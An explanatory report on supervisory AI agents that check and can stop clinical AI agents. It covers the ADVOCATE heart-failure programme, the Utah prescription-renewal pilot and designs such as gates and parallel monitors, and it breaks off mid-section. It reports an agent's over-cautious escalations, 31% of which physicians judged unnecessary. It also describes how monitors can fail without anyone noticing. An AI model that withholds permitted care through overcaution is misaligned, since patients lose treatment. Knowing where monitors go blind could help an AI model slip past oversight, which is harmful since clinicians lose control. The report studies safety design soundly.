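# Supervisory AI agents that control clinical AI agents: design, organisational objectives and human oversight

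## What a supervisory agent does, and the programme now building one

A supervisory agent in health care is an AI system that checks another AI system, called a clinical agent, during patient care. The clinical agent carries out a defined clinical task, such as adjusting heart-failure medicines, and takes actions as well as giving advice. The supervisory agent examines the information the clinical agent receives and the actions it proposes. It can release a proposed action, hold it, redirect it to a human clinician or stop the clinical agent.

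As a safeguard, a doctor or nurse now usually approves each of the software's suggestions before anything happens to the patient. This takes clinicians' time, which limits how many patients the software can help. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds ambitious health technology, wants to remove the approval step for some decisions. Its call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), describes this as the overarching goal of the supervisory agent. The ADVOCATE programme made its awards in September 2026, so its requirements are still targets.

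### What makes software an agent

A chatbot answers questions, while an agent works towards a goal over many steps and changes things along the way. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* (Kantor, 2026) defines an agent as a model (the trained neural network) embedded in a "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools, permissions, a configuration and a task. The harness runs a loop in which the agent takes in the current situation, works out a next step, acts through a tool, observes the result and revises its plan.

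Suppose a patient on heart-failure medicines reports feeling dizzy. A chatbot might advise sitting down and calling the clinic. A clinical agent with the right permissions could fetch the week's home blood-pressure readings, look up the last blood test in the electronic health record (EHR, the software in which a health organisation keeps patient data and places orders), order a lower dose, book a repeat test and return to the case when the result arrives. The patient sees one message and perhaps a changed prescription. The agent may take dozens of steps in between, or thousands in Kantor's account of agentic systems generally, and the user often sees none of them. A clinician in charge of such a system has to govern a process, which takes a different skill from spotting a mistake in an answer.

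In a short review, Ardic (2026) distinguishes clinical AI agents from older decision-support software because they plan towards a goal, use tools and adjust to intermediate results. Ardic treats human oversight as a deployment safeguard, not a defining feature of agents, so whoever deploys an agent has to build the oversight separately. Ardic also found that the evidence so far consists largely of technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with little prospective testing in routine care.

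### Two jobs that both go by "supervisor"

People who build AI systems use the word "supervisor" for two different jobs. An orchestrator splits up a large task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. A supervisory agent checks and controls what agents do, and has the power to prevent an action.

A single system can do both. As Kantor defines it, an orchestrator interprets the user's goal, divides it into subtasks, picks the tools or subagents for each, monitors their intermediate outputs and assembles the final result. But an orchestrator may monitor only to get the task finished, for instance by detecting that a subagent returned an empty file and running it again. The definition does not require it to check whether a dose is dangerous, or give it the power to block an order from entering the EHR. A health organisation offered a "supervisor" should find out which of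 these powers the product has.

Using one system as both orchestrator and safety check also carries a risk. Kantor warns that an orchestrator that starts from a false premise can act on it, call subagents and spread the error through queries, analyses and orders until even a careful user cannot reconstruct what happened. If the same orchestrator is also the only safety check, it may well check the resulting order against the same false premise.

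ARPA-H puts the checking job in a separate system, developed and trained independently of the clinical agent. As the agency specifies it, the supervisory agent continuously evaluates what patients tell the clinical agent and what the clinical agent produces. It assesses four things:

- the risk of acting or of failing to act
- how urgent the patient's condition is
- whether the clinical agent's output is accurate
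- how uncertain its reasoning is

On that basis, it either lets the action proceed or routes it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisory agent must trigger a hard stop and move that agent into safe mode, a restricted state that allows only low-risk actions or none. It also keeps an audit log of everything the clinical agent does.

ARPA-H notes that the clinical agent and the supervisory agent could each consist of several agents, and either one could still have an orchestrator inside it. Safety depends on keeping the system that can hold an action outside the system that proposes it.

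### Heart-failure treatment in outline

ADVOCATE's test case is heart failure, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs, or can do so only at abnormally high pressure. Doctors classify it by ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. For patients with a low ejection fraction, the American and European guidelines recommend the same four classes of medicine. *Optimization and Real-World Implementation of Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy in Heart Failure*, a review from April 2026, calls these the foundational pillars of treatment.

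| Class | Common example | Main things to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Angiotensin receptor-neprilysin inhibitor, or an ACE inhibitor or angiotensin receptor blocker where that is not feasible | Sacubitril-valsartan | Blood pressure, potassium, kidney function |
| Beta-blocker | Bisoprolol | Pulse, blood pressure |
| Mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist | Spironolactone | Potassium, kidney function |
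| SGLT2 inhibitor | Dapagliflozin | Kidney function, fluid balance |

Clinicians start most of these at a low dose and raise it in steps to the target dose or the highest dose the patient can tolerate, a process called titration. *Nurse led titration of guideline-directed medical therapy for heart failure* explains that current guidance favours starting all four classes quickly over raising one to its maximum before adding the next. Before each increase, the clinician checks blood pressure, potassium and kidney function, usually measured through creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less.

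Much of this work is repetitive, but mistakes can cause serious harm. Rahul Deo, chief medical officer of Atman Health, one of the companies ADVOCATE funds, said in the company's award announcement (Atman Health, 2026) that one wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm.

Excessive caution can also do harm. Bellicini (2026), in *Bradycardia, Hyperkalemia, Renal Dysfunction, and Hypoglycemia in Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy*, argues that the heart failure treatments best proven to save lives are also the ones clinicians most often interrupt. Modest rises in potassium or creatinine, a slower pulse and slightly lower blood pressure are usually predictable effects of the medicines, and clinicians who mistake them for toxicity reduce the dose or stop the medicine too early. A supervisory agent that held every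 dose increase after a small rise in creatinine would make the same mistake, which is why the risk of inaction belongs on ARPA-H's list.

Under-treatment is common. Atman Health says that about 1% of eligible patients in major registries are on target doses of at least three of the four drug classes. Tempus, another funded company, says that fewer than 25% of patients with heart failure receive all the care that guidelines recommend. The two figures measure different things, and both companies have a product to sell, but the medical reviews also describe persistent under-use and report that few patients reach target doses.

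### ADVOCATE: aims and parts

ARPA-H published the call for proposals on 13 January 2026. The requirements and error limits described here follow that original text, which the agency has since amended, so anyone designing to them should check the amendments.

Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, said in TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push* that it aims to build technology that can do essentially "everything a clinician can do over the phone". The argument for it is better access to care, since nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist and heart-failure treatment needs repeated contact over months.

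ADVOCATE has three technical areas, which its documents label TA1, TA2 and TA3.

TA1 is the clinical agent. A patient's doctor would "prescribe" it, and it would interact directly with the patient between visits. It would use data from the EHR and wearable devices, answer questions, change appointments and, for defined conditions, issue and change prescriptions.

TA2, the supervisory agent, must be disease-agnostic, meaning it can also oversee clinical agents for illnesses other than cardiovascular disease. ARPA-H ruled out proposals for a supervisor limited to one disease. But the teams will tune and validate TA2 on cardiovascular care, and the trials will enrol heart patients, so evidence from patients with other diseases will have to come from outside ADVOCATE.

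TA3 consists of the health systems that deploy both agents. They supply patient data and EHR test environments, decide how the agents fit into clinical work and run the trials. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, an organisation that bid for TA3 could not bid for either agent, which keeps the builders separate from the test sites.

How much human involvement will remain is not fully settled. TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* described agents that adjust cardiac care plans without oversight by a human cardiologist. However, the call for proposals requires the health systems to set clear limits on autonomous decisions, with a clinician's approval needed in high-risk scenarios that the health systems must identify. Apadula, in *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program*, a consultancy's summary of the call's second amendment, reports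 that a high degree of automation became a primary consideration in judging proposals for both agents. ARPA-H also told bidders that it prefers more automation.

That amendment also narrowed the medical scope. In January, ARPA-H had aimed the programme at people with heart failure or a previous heart attack, but Apadula reports that the amended clinical agent covers only heart failure. The agency's answers to bidders now define the target population as people who have heart failure with reduced or preserved ejection fraction, although other answers on the same page still quote the older wording. The preserved group matters to anyone planning to use the results because the four-class scheme above applies to reduced ejection fraction.

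### Timetable, money and teams

The original plan runs for 39 months.

| Stage | Length | Planned work | Limit on the clinical agent's serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1A | 12 months | Build prototypes of both agents; test them on synthetic patient data from month 9 | Below 5% |
| Phase 1B | 12 months | Connect the agents to EHRs and prepare regulatory submissions; compare the clinical agent with cardiologists from month 21 | Below 3% |
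| Phase 2 | 15 months | Randomise patients to the agents or to usual care | None given |

ARPA-H can drop teams after each of the first two stages. If the schedule starts with the awards in September 2026, patients would enter the randomised studies in late 2028 at the earliest and the programme would end around December 2029. Within 24 months of their contracts, the clinical-agent teams must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States.

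ARPA-H awarded contracts to six teams. When it announced the awards, it put the programme's budget at $62.7 million, of which it has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year. It said the programme would last four years, longer than the 39 months originally planned.

| Team | Part | Planned contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Atman Health | Clinical agent | A voice-first system with a separate engine for clinical decisions |
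| Tempus AI | Clinical agent | An extension of its patient app, Olivia |
| Updoc | Clinical agent | A conversational system whose actions must pass clinician-built rules |
| Stanford University | Supervisory agent | A three-stage checking system |
| Duke University | Deployment | Testing across five health systems and rural sites |
| Kaiser Permanente | Deployment | Use across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics |

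The announcement gives no award amounts for individual teams. Tempus reported an award of up to $9.5 million. Pennic (2026), in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*, reports an award of up to $9.2 million to Updoc, which is working with Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the agents independently of the teams that build them.

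The programme has three clinical agents but only one supervisory agent, which Stanford is building. It will oversee clinical agents built in three different ways, which will be a useful test of whether one supervisor can handle products from several makers. ARPA-H can compare the clinical agents and keep the best, but it has no second supervisory agent to fall back on. If Stanford's falls short, the agency would have to delay the trials, run them with more human review than it intended, or find a replacement.

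News since the awards has been about preparation. On 14 September, Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* introduced SYMPHONY, the Duke-led consortium that will test the agents, with the American Heart Association as a partner. On 10 November, Atman Health (2026) named an advisory board that includes Robert Califf, twice commissioner of the FDA, and repeated its aim of filing with the agency within the first 24 months. In early December, ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page still described the supervisory "overseer" as something the programme will develop and listed no results.

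### Whose aims guide the agents

The original call requires each health system to have automated control of the clinical agent "based on organizational objectives and inputs from Supervisory agent" by the end of Phase 1B. This requirement has drawn little public comment. Once the clinical agent is in use, the supervisory agent's judgement of risk and the health organisation's own aims would both influence how it behaves. Those aims might be fewer hospital admissions, shorter waits, lower costs or less work for clinicians.

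ARPA-H assigned this task to the health systems, although the supervisory agent will exercise much of the control. The table containing the requirement sets no threshold for meeting it, lists no acceptable objectives and gives no rule for when an objective conflicts with a safety warning. For example, an organisation that wants to save clinicians' time may prefer fewer escalations (cases sent to a human for decision), even when the supervisory agent's uncertainty about a dose is a reason to escalate. Each health system will have to settle such conflicts in the rules, limits and priorities it gives the supervisory agent.

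### An invented clinic

The consequences are easier to calculate with a fixed example, an invented clinic that treats people with heart failure. Its clinical agent proposes 1,000 medicine changes a week, each of which starts or stops a medicine or raises or lowers a dose. Of these, 30 are serious errors, which could cause a patient significant harm. The other 970 count as sound, ignoring small flaws to keep the arithmetic simple.

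The 3% error rate comes from ADVOCATE, which requires the clinical agent to stay below 3% in Phase 1B, the second of the programme's three stages. The invented clinic, at exactly 3%, would just miss this target. The target is for testing before the randomised studies begin, and a real clinic could do better or worse. ARPA-H's table does not specify whether the rate applies to actions, conversations or patients. In the invented clinic it applies to proposed medicine changes. Omissions, such as a needed dose increase that the agent never proposes, are also serious errors when they could do significant harm, but they are not counted in the 1,000 proposed changes and would add to the 30 errors.

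Two of the week's proposals show what the supervisory agent has to do. Both would raise spironolactone, a drug that increases potassium, from 25 to 50 milligrams a day. The first patient has stable kidney function and a potassium level of 4.4 millimoles per litre, well within the normal range, so the change is sound. The second patient's potassium was 5.8 in a test at an outside laboratory yesterday, which is clearly too high, but the clinical agent used last month's result. That change is one of the 30. Because the two orders are worded identically, a supervisory agent can tell them apart only if it checks the patient's data as well as the order.

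With no check, the clinic would let 30 serious errors through every week, or about 1,560 a year. If clinicians approved every change, as the usual safeguard requires, they would read 1,000 proposals a week, of which about one in 33 would contain a serious error.

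## Deciding which clinical actions the agent may take

A health organisation can sort the clinical agent's possible actions into those that need a clinician's prior approval and delegated actions, which the agent may take without that approval. In ADVOCATE, each health system has to choose which actions to delegate.

### Grading an action

The first step is to list the clinical actions the agent might take, with each entry narrow enough to carry one kind of risk. "Manage medicines" is too broad, while "raise bisoprolol by one dose step" is about right. Starting, raising, lowering and stopping the same drug need separate entries because they go wrong in different ways. Raising spironolactone can push potassium too high, whereas stopping it needlessly deprives patients of a treatment that helps them live longer.

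For each entry, clinicians and pharmacists then answer four questions:

- How severe is the worst harm that a wrong action could plausibly cause?
- Can someone undo the action, and would that also undo the harm?
- How much time is there to correct a mistake, and what would bring it to light?
- How recent, complete and reliable are the data behind the action?

They also need to grade the harm of acting late or not at all. Otherwise the list will favour caution even where it hurts patients.

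The organisation can use these answers to choose one of four permissions for each action. It can allow an action outright if a mistake would do little harm and be easy to correct. It can allow an action within limits if serious harm is possible but measurable conditions, such as a recent blood pressure above a set minimum, exclude most of the dangerous cases. It should require approval if no such conditions are reliable enough and the patient can safely wait. It should forbid an action if a sound decision needs something the agent cannot obtain, such as a physical examination.

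One bad grade should be enough to move an action to a stricter permission, so the grades should not be added into a single score. Good data cannot make up for irreversible harm, and an easily reversed action is still dangerous if nobody will notice the error. The permission restricts the agent only once the software enforces it.

### Five heart-failure actions

The table grades five actions for the invented clinic. A real clinic's cardiologists and pharmacists could reasonably disagree with some of the grades.

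| Action | Harm if wrong | Chance to correct it | Data needed | Harm if nobody acts | Starting permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an appointment | Usually a short delay | Good, until the original date | Calendar, reason for the visit | A missed visit | Allow, except for visits that check on a treatment |
| Diet advice | Usually slight | Good, unless the patient has already followed it | Medicine list, potassium, kidney function | Poorer control of salt and fluid | Allow, using approved content |
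| Raising a beta-blocker dose | Slow pulse, low blood pressure, fainting, worse heart failure | Usually good over days, by lowering the dose | Recent pulse, blood pressure and symptoms | Patient stays below the target dose | Allow within limits |
| Starting a potassium-raising medicine | Dangerous heart rhythm | Good only if a blood test finds the problem early | Recent potassium and kidney tests, full medicine list | Patient goes without a foundational treatment | Require approval |
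| Responding to new breathlessness | Death, if false reassurance delays care | Poor: perhaps hours or less | Patient's account, with no examination | Death | Forbid treatment and reassurance; allow immediate escalation |

Moving an appointment can harm a patient, so the agent needs to know why a visit was booked before it moves it. The visit may be for the blood test that checks potassium after a new prescription, and postponing that test by three weeks removes the clinic's best chance of catching a problem early.

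Diet advice can carry a similar hidden risk. Many salt substitutes replace sodium with potassium, so recommending one could suit one patient but harm another who takes spironolactone. ARPA-H lists nutrition support among the agent's "non-device" functions, while autonomous prescription changes meet the FDA's definition of a medical device. This distinction affects regulation, but the clinic still has to grade the clinical risk.

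Raising a beta-blocker dose is suitable to delegate within limits because the main warning signs are easy to measure at home. The limits might allow the agent to raise the dose one step at a time, and only if pulse and blood pressure are above set minimums, the readings are from the past few days, and the patient has had no fainting or new fluid retention. If a reading is missing, the agent should need approval to raise the dose.

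Starting spironolactone is harder to delegate because the danger shows up in a blood test, and the patient may feel nothing. But if proposals wait two weeks for a clinician's approval, patients lose two weeks of treatment, so an approval requirement should come with a deadline. Approval also doesn't fix poor data. A clinician who had not seen the outside laboratory's result for the invented clinic's second patient would probably approve the higher dose too. Whoever makes the decision, the clinic needs a rule on how recent the result must be and where the agent must look for it.

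New breathlessness does not fit the "require approval" category because waiting for approval is dangerous. The clinic can instead allow the agent to alert the clinical team and direct the patient to emergency care immediately, but not to decide that the symptom is harmless or treat it without a clinician.

Each permission needs evidence specific to that action. ARPA-H's original targets require more than 95% of the agent's actions to be appropriate by the end of Phase 1B, but that figure pools prescriptions with tasks such as care navigation and data processing. Suppose 80% of an agent's actions are routine and 20% are prescription changes. If 99% of the routine actions and 80% of the prescription changes are appropriate, the agent meets the target with a pooled score of 95.2%, even though one in five prescription changes is inappropriate. Triage has a separate target, also above 95%, which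 would still permit nearly one poor decision in 20.

### Published levels of autonomy

Some researchers grade the whole system by how much it may do. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sets out four levels for medical large language models (LLMs), which interpret and generate text, and matches each level to the evidence a developer should provide.

| Level | What the system may do | Evidence to ask for |
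|---|---|---|
| L0: inform | Explain medical topics, with no personal advice | Accuracy, completeness and readability |
| L1: transform and aggregate | Extract, organise and summarise records | Correct extraction, coverage of key facts, and answers that the sources support |
| L2: decision support | Recommend care for a particular patient, with no action | Consistent reasoning, confidence that matches accuracy, and rates of unsafe or guideline-breaking advice |
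| L3: supervised agent | Plan tasks and draft orders for a clinician to sign off | Whole tasks completed under supervision, correct use of software tools, and a traceable record of each step |

The levels are cumulative, so an agent that drafts orders can also misread a record or give inconsistent advice. An agent that uses tools can also reach the right decision and then send a malformed order. Ye and colleagues report that agents connected to EHRs still often fail this way.

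Even L3, the highest level on the scale, requires a clinician to sign off each action, so the scale does not cover delegated actions. A high success rate at L3 may count cases where clinicians corrected the agent's mistakes before they reached a patient. To justify delegation, an organisation needs to know how often the agent's original proposals were wrong. It could find this out in shadow mode, where the agent runs on real cases without affecting care.

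Ye and colleagues expect future systems to carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps without a sign-off for each one. They argue such systems should act only when they can meet a target level of risk and should otherwise defer to a human. In their example, 99% accuracy on 20% of the work is better than 80% accuracy on 80% of it.

Out of 1,000 proposals, the cautious system acts on 200 and gets two wrong, while the bolder one acts on 800 and gets 160 wrong. The cautious system is safer, but it saves far less work because it leaves clinicians with 800 cases to review instead of 200. A sensible first permission may therefore cover only a small part of the agent's work, and an organisation that expects immediate savings will be tempted to widen it too soon.

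### How the ADVOCATE teams constrain their agents

The three companies building clinical agents for ADVOCATE put the medical decision in different places. Their designs are still plans or company descriptions.

In Atman Health's system, an LLM talks to patients by phone and chat and interprets their records, while a separate engine makes the clinical decisions. The engine is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output. Atman says it contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria, 9,600 pairings of medicines with the conditions they treat, 6,900 titration profiles and over 100 symptom-triage flows. The engine checks for reasons not to give a medicine before proposing it, and records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. Atman plans to test the system in shadow mode at one centre before applying for FDA authorisation.

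According to ARPA-H, Updoc uses a rules system built by clinicians to check every action that the conversational system proposes against approved protocols before the action goes ahead. The rules system can block a bad action, but it cannot add a good one that the conversational system failed to propose, such as a needed dose increase.

Tempus's extension of its Olivia app would continuously watch health records and data from home heart-rate monitors, and run a deeper analysis when it detects a meaningful change. Tempus says the extension will manage symptoms, medicines, virtual rehabilitation and scheduling. Neither Tempus nor ARPA-H explains in its award announcement how the agent will choose a dose or what will stop a dangerous one. A health organisation would need to ask about both before letting the agent change any medicine.

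Fixed rules have a clear advantage because people can inspect them. A pharmacist can read the rule for starting spironolactone, see which potassium limit it uses and run old cases through it. When a rule causes an error, the organisation can find the rule, correct it and check that the correction works. Such checks give much less certainty with an LLM. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which changes to a prompt's wording or format altered a model's medical answers, and others in which a model's stated reasons did not reflect what had produced its answer.

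However, the engine can still apply a sound rule to a wrong value, because Atman's LLM interprets the patient's records before the engine decides. If the LLM missed the outside laboratory's potassium result, the engine could correctly apply its limit to last month's value and raise the dose.

Rules also miss situations that nobody thought to describe. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) argues that fixed-threshold systems often miss trends, competing priorities and the setting of care, especially in sudden kidney injury. Suppose a patient's potassium rises from 4.2 to 4.9 in three weeks while a stomach bug keeps them from eating and drinking. A rule that checks only that the latest result is below 5.0 would allow a dose increase. Clinicians can add a rule for this pattern only after someone has thought of it.

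A large set of rules is hard to check for interactions. Clinicians could review 9,000 criteria one by one, but not the roughly 40 million pairs those criteria form. Testing on many patient cases is the only practical way to find out whether any pairs interact badly. Thongprayoon and colleagues still want agents to work within preset safety boundaries, which seems right for clear prohibitions. Rules are good at stopping known dangers, and a supervisory agent that examines the whole case may catch some of the others.

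### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

The closest real-world test of delegated prescribing is in Utah, where the telehealth company Doctronic has built an agent that renews existing prescriptions. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, January 2026) describes the programme as the first state-approved one in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

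The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more, so the pilot's current status is worth checking.

In Utah's experiment, the agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, reports that 192 drugs are eligible.

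A patient first proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a source of pharmacy dispensing records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the agent sends it to the pharmacy. If the agent finds conflicting information, a newer prescription or signs of a complication, it sends the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one.

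Doctronic also promised that a language model would review every patient conversation. The company owns both the agent and this monitor, so the monitor lacks the independence that ARPA-H wants from a supervisory agent.

Under the agreement, human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every decision before the order reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision after the order reaches the pharmacy. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Press accounts differ on the details. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second phase. These differences may be reporting errors, or they may reflect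 later changes to the plan, which the state can amend in writing.

### What the pilot has found so far

About seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in its first phase, so its published results do not directly measure renewals without a physician. Fierce Healthcare reported that, over the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

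For every 1,000 requests, that means about 720 recommended renewals. The first reviewer would accept 655 of them and the second another 43, leaving about 22 that neither accepted.

The 97% figure is biased in the agent's favour because only the disputed renewals had a second review. A second reviewer might have doubted some of the other 655. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who judged each case on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to find an important test result, the reviewers could miss it too. The state has started an independent review.

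The agent declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of its clinical escalations and called the remaining 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said the company could tune the system to approve more. This would reduce delays, but physicians would no longer review some of the cases they now see, so the company would need to test the new setting before relying on it.

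In a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, the treatment plan from Doctronic's system matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But those visits mostly tested whether the system could respond to a new problem, while a renewal decision depends on whether a long-term medicine is still safe.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its agent and physicians disagreed. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

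The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement too late and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed to safeguards already in the pilot and said it looked forward to involving the board more. The Office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

### How much of the record a renewal needs

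A dispensing record shows which medicines a patient collected, but it doesn't include blood results and may not show that a hospital recently stopped a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's EHR before renewing a prescription. It concluded that the company should encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, but should still serve those who decline both.

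The Office argued that a strict rule would exclude many people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It added that human prescribers and pharmacists also often renew medicines with little information, and that refusing a renewal can do harm. It cited an estimate that links missed medicines to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. That figure covers every reason for missing medicines, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths.

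The comparison with human practice is weaker than it first appears. The Office acknowledged that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, while an agent working by text has neither advantage. It also accepted that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness.

The Office argued that a full record would add only modest safety because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list attached to the agreement includes sacubitril-valsartan and spironolactone, both of which require potassium and kidney checks. These two may have been among the several higher-risk medicines that experts had removed before launch, which the memorandum does not name. If they are still on the list, the Office's argument does not hold for some of the heart-failure patients who could use the service.

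The memorandum also gives examples of drug-by-drug grading. The Office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm medicine, from the list. For apixaban, a blood thinner, it proposed requiring current blood results, regular physician visits, and questions about bleeding before every renewal, with any positive answer sending the case to a physician. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it proposed a test of kidney function and blood salts within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90. It proposed no equivalent conditions for spironolactone or sacubitril-valsartan.

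## Dividing the work between the two agents

Once a clinic has decided which actions to delegate, it has to decide when the supervisory agent checks each one and whether the action waits for the result. An early, thorough check can prevent more harm, but it adds delay and costs more to run.

### One dose change through four arrangements

The second patient at the invented clinic is a good test case. The clinical agent plans to double the patient's spironolactone dose but hasn't seen yesterday's potassium result of 5.8. The clinic has delegated such increases within limits, and a supervisory agent would find the newer result if it searched for it.

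Suppose the clinic has only an orchestrator, whose goal is to improve the patient's treatment. It requests recent blood results from one agent and the next dose step from another, then combines their answers into an order. The potassium value it receives is last month's, but the order goes through because both answers arrived and the task is complete. The clinic could instruct the orchestrator to request outside results, which might prevent this particular error, but the orchestrator would still have no separate duty to stop a dangerous order.

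With a gate, the EHR accepts the clinical agent's dose increase only after the supervisory agent releases it. The supervisory agent searches for newer results, finds the 5.8 and sends the case to a clinician, who would probably lower the dose or stop the drug. The patient never gets a prescription for 50 milligrams. However, the week's 970 sound changes have to wait for the same check. A minute's wait hardly matters for tablets that a patient will collect tomorrow, but alerts about new breathlessness should bypass the gate.

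With a parallel monitor, the order goes to the EHR and to the supervisory agent at the same time. Two minutes later, the supervisory agent finds the potassium result of 5.8 and tries to cancel the prescription. That works if the pharmacy hasn't filled it. If the patient already has the tablets, somebody has to reach them before they take the higher dose. A monitor therefore suits actions that leave time for a correction. It can also detect patterns across many orders, such as a clinical agent raising spironolactone doses twice as often as it did last month.

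A staged check starts with a quick, simple test of every proposal, releases the ordinary ones and sends the doubtful ones to slower, more demanding tests. The second patient's order looks ordinary, so it may well be released after the first test. Staging determines how much effort goes into each check, but the clinic still has to choose whether orders wait for the result, so a staged check can work as a gate or as a monitor.

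| Arrangement | Delay for a sound change | Computing cost | What it can prevent | If the supervisor fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Time to assign tasks and combine answers | Several model calls per task | Missing or unfinished steps; dangerous orders only if it has instructions to look for them | Work stops |
| Gate | Every change waits | One full check per change | Harm from any error it detects | Changes stop or go through unchecked, depending on the setting |
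| Parallel monitor | None | One full check per change | Harm that develops more slowly than the correction | Changes continue unwatched |
| Staged check | Short for most changes if they wait, longer for doubtful ones | Low on average | Harm from errors that the cheap tests send on | Depends on which stage fails |

The clinic needs to decide in advance whether a failed gate will hold every medicine change or let them all through. Holding them is safer for a few hours, but at 1,000 proposals a week, about 200 would build up each working day, and clinicians would have to clear them before patients missed treatment they needed.

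A failed monitor is easy to miss because orders keep flowing as usual. One remedy is to put the clinical agent into safe mode whenever it stops receiving a regular signal from the monitor. In a staged check, the worst fault may be a simple first test that releases every case. The more intensive second test would then have nothing to examine, and staff could mistake the lack of flagged cases for an unusually good week. They can spot this fault by tracking how many cases reach each stage.

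The invented clinic could sensibly use a gate for medicine changes and a monitor for appointments and approved diet advice. ADVOCATE also seems to need both. The original call describes a gate, and in its award announcement ARPA-H also expects the supervisory agent to monitor the clinical agents continuously after deployment and detect unsafe recommendations in real time. Updoc's clinical agent already has a gate in its rules system, so a change it proposes could have to pass two gates.

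### What an orchestrator adds

Orchestrators are common in medical AI, partly because they suit work that draws on many kinds of data. Microsoft's *Developing next-generation cancer care management with multi-agent orchestration* describes one for tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Its "healthcare agent orchestrator" coordinates separate agents that put the patient's history in order, examine scans and pathology slides, work out the cancer's stage, consult treatment guidelines, search for clinical trials and write a report. It also maintains the agents' shared memory.

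The specialists who read the report are the safeguard in this design. Microsoft states that the orchestrator is for research and development, is not intended for clinical use as it stands, and has not had its performance for diagnosis or treatment established. It also leaves customers to verify the outputs. A health organisation that used the orchestrator to change medicines would have to add the safety check itself.

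Supervisors that delegate predate today's language models. In *Un système multi-agents d'aide à la décision clinique fondé sur des ontologies*, Shen, Jacquet-Andrieu and Colloc (2020) describe a "supervisor agent" that takes a case through diagnosis, prognosis, treatment and follow-up, and assigns each step to a specialist agent. They acknowledge that the supervisor's interface can become overloaded.

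The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that 36% of studies of clinical multi-agent systems used a supervisor that delegates tasks to other agents and combines their results, while 45% used a pipeline in which each agent passes its output to the next. Another 9% had several agents attempt the same task and then combined their results, for example by voting. None of these patterns, as the review describes them, requires an agent with the power to hold an action.

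### The Mount Sinai experiment

Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, tested how orchestration performs when many tasks arrive together. The tasks were finding abstracts of cancer papers, extracting fields from hospital discharge notes, and calculating doses. In one design, a single agent received the whole batch and could use every tool. In the other, an orchestrator gave each task to a separate worker agent with one tool, then merged the answers.

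The batches contained 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 tasks. The team ran both designs with four language models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B. Software scored the answers and accepted only exact matches, apart from differences in capitalisation and spacing.

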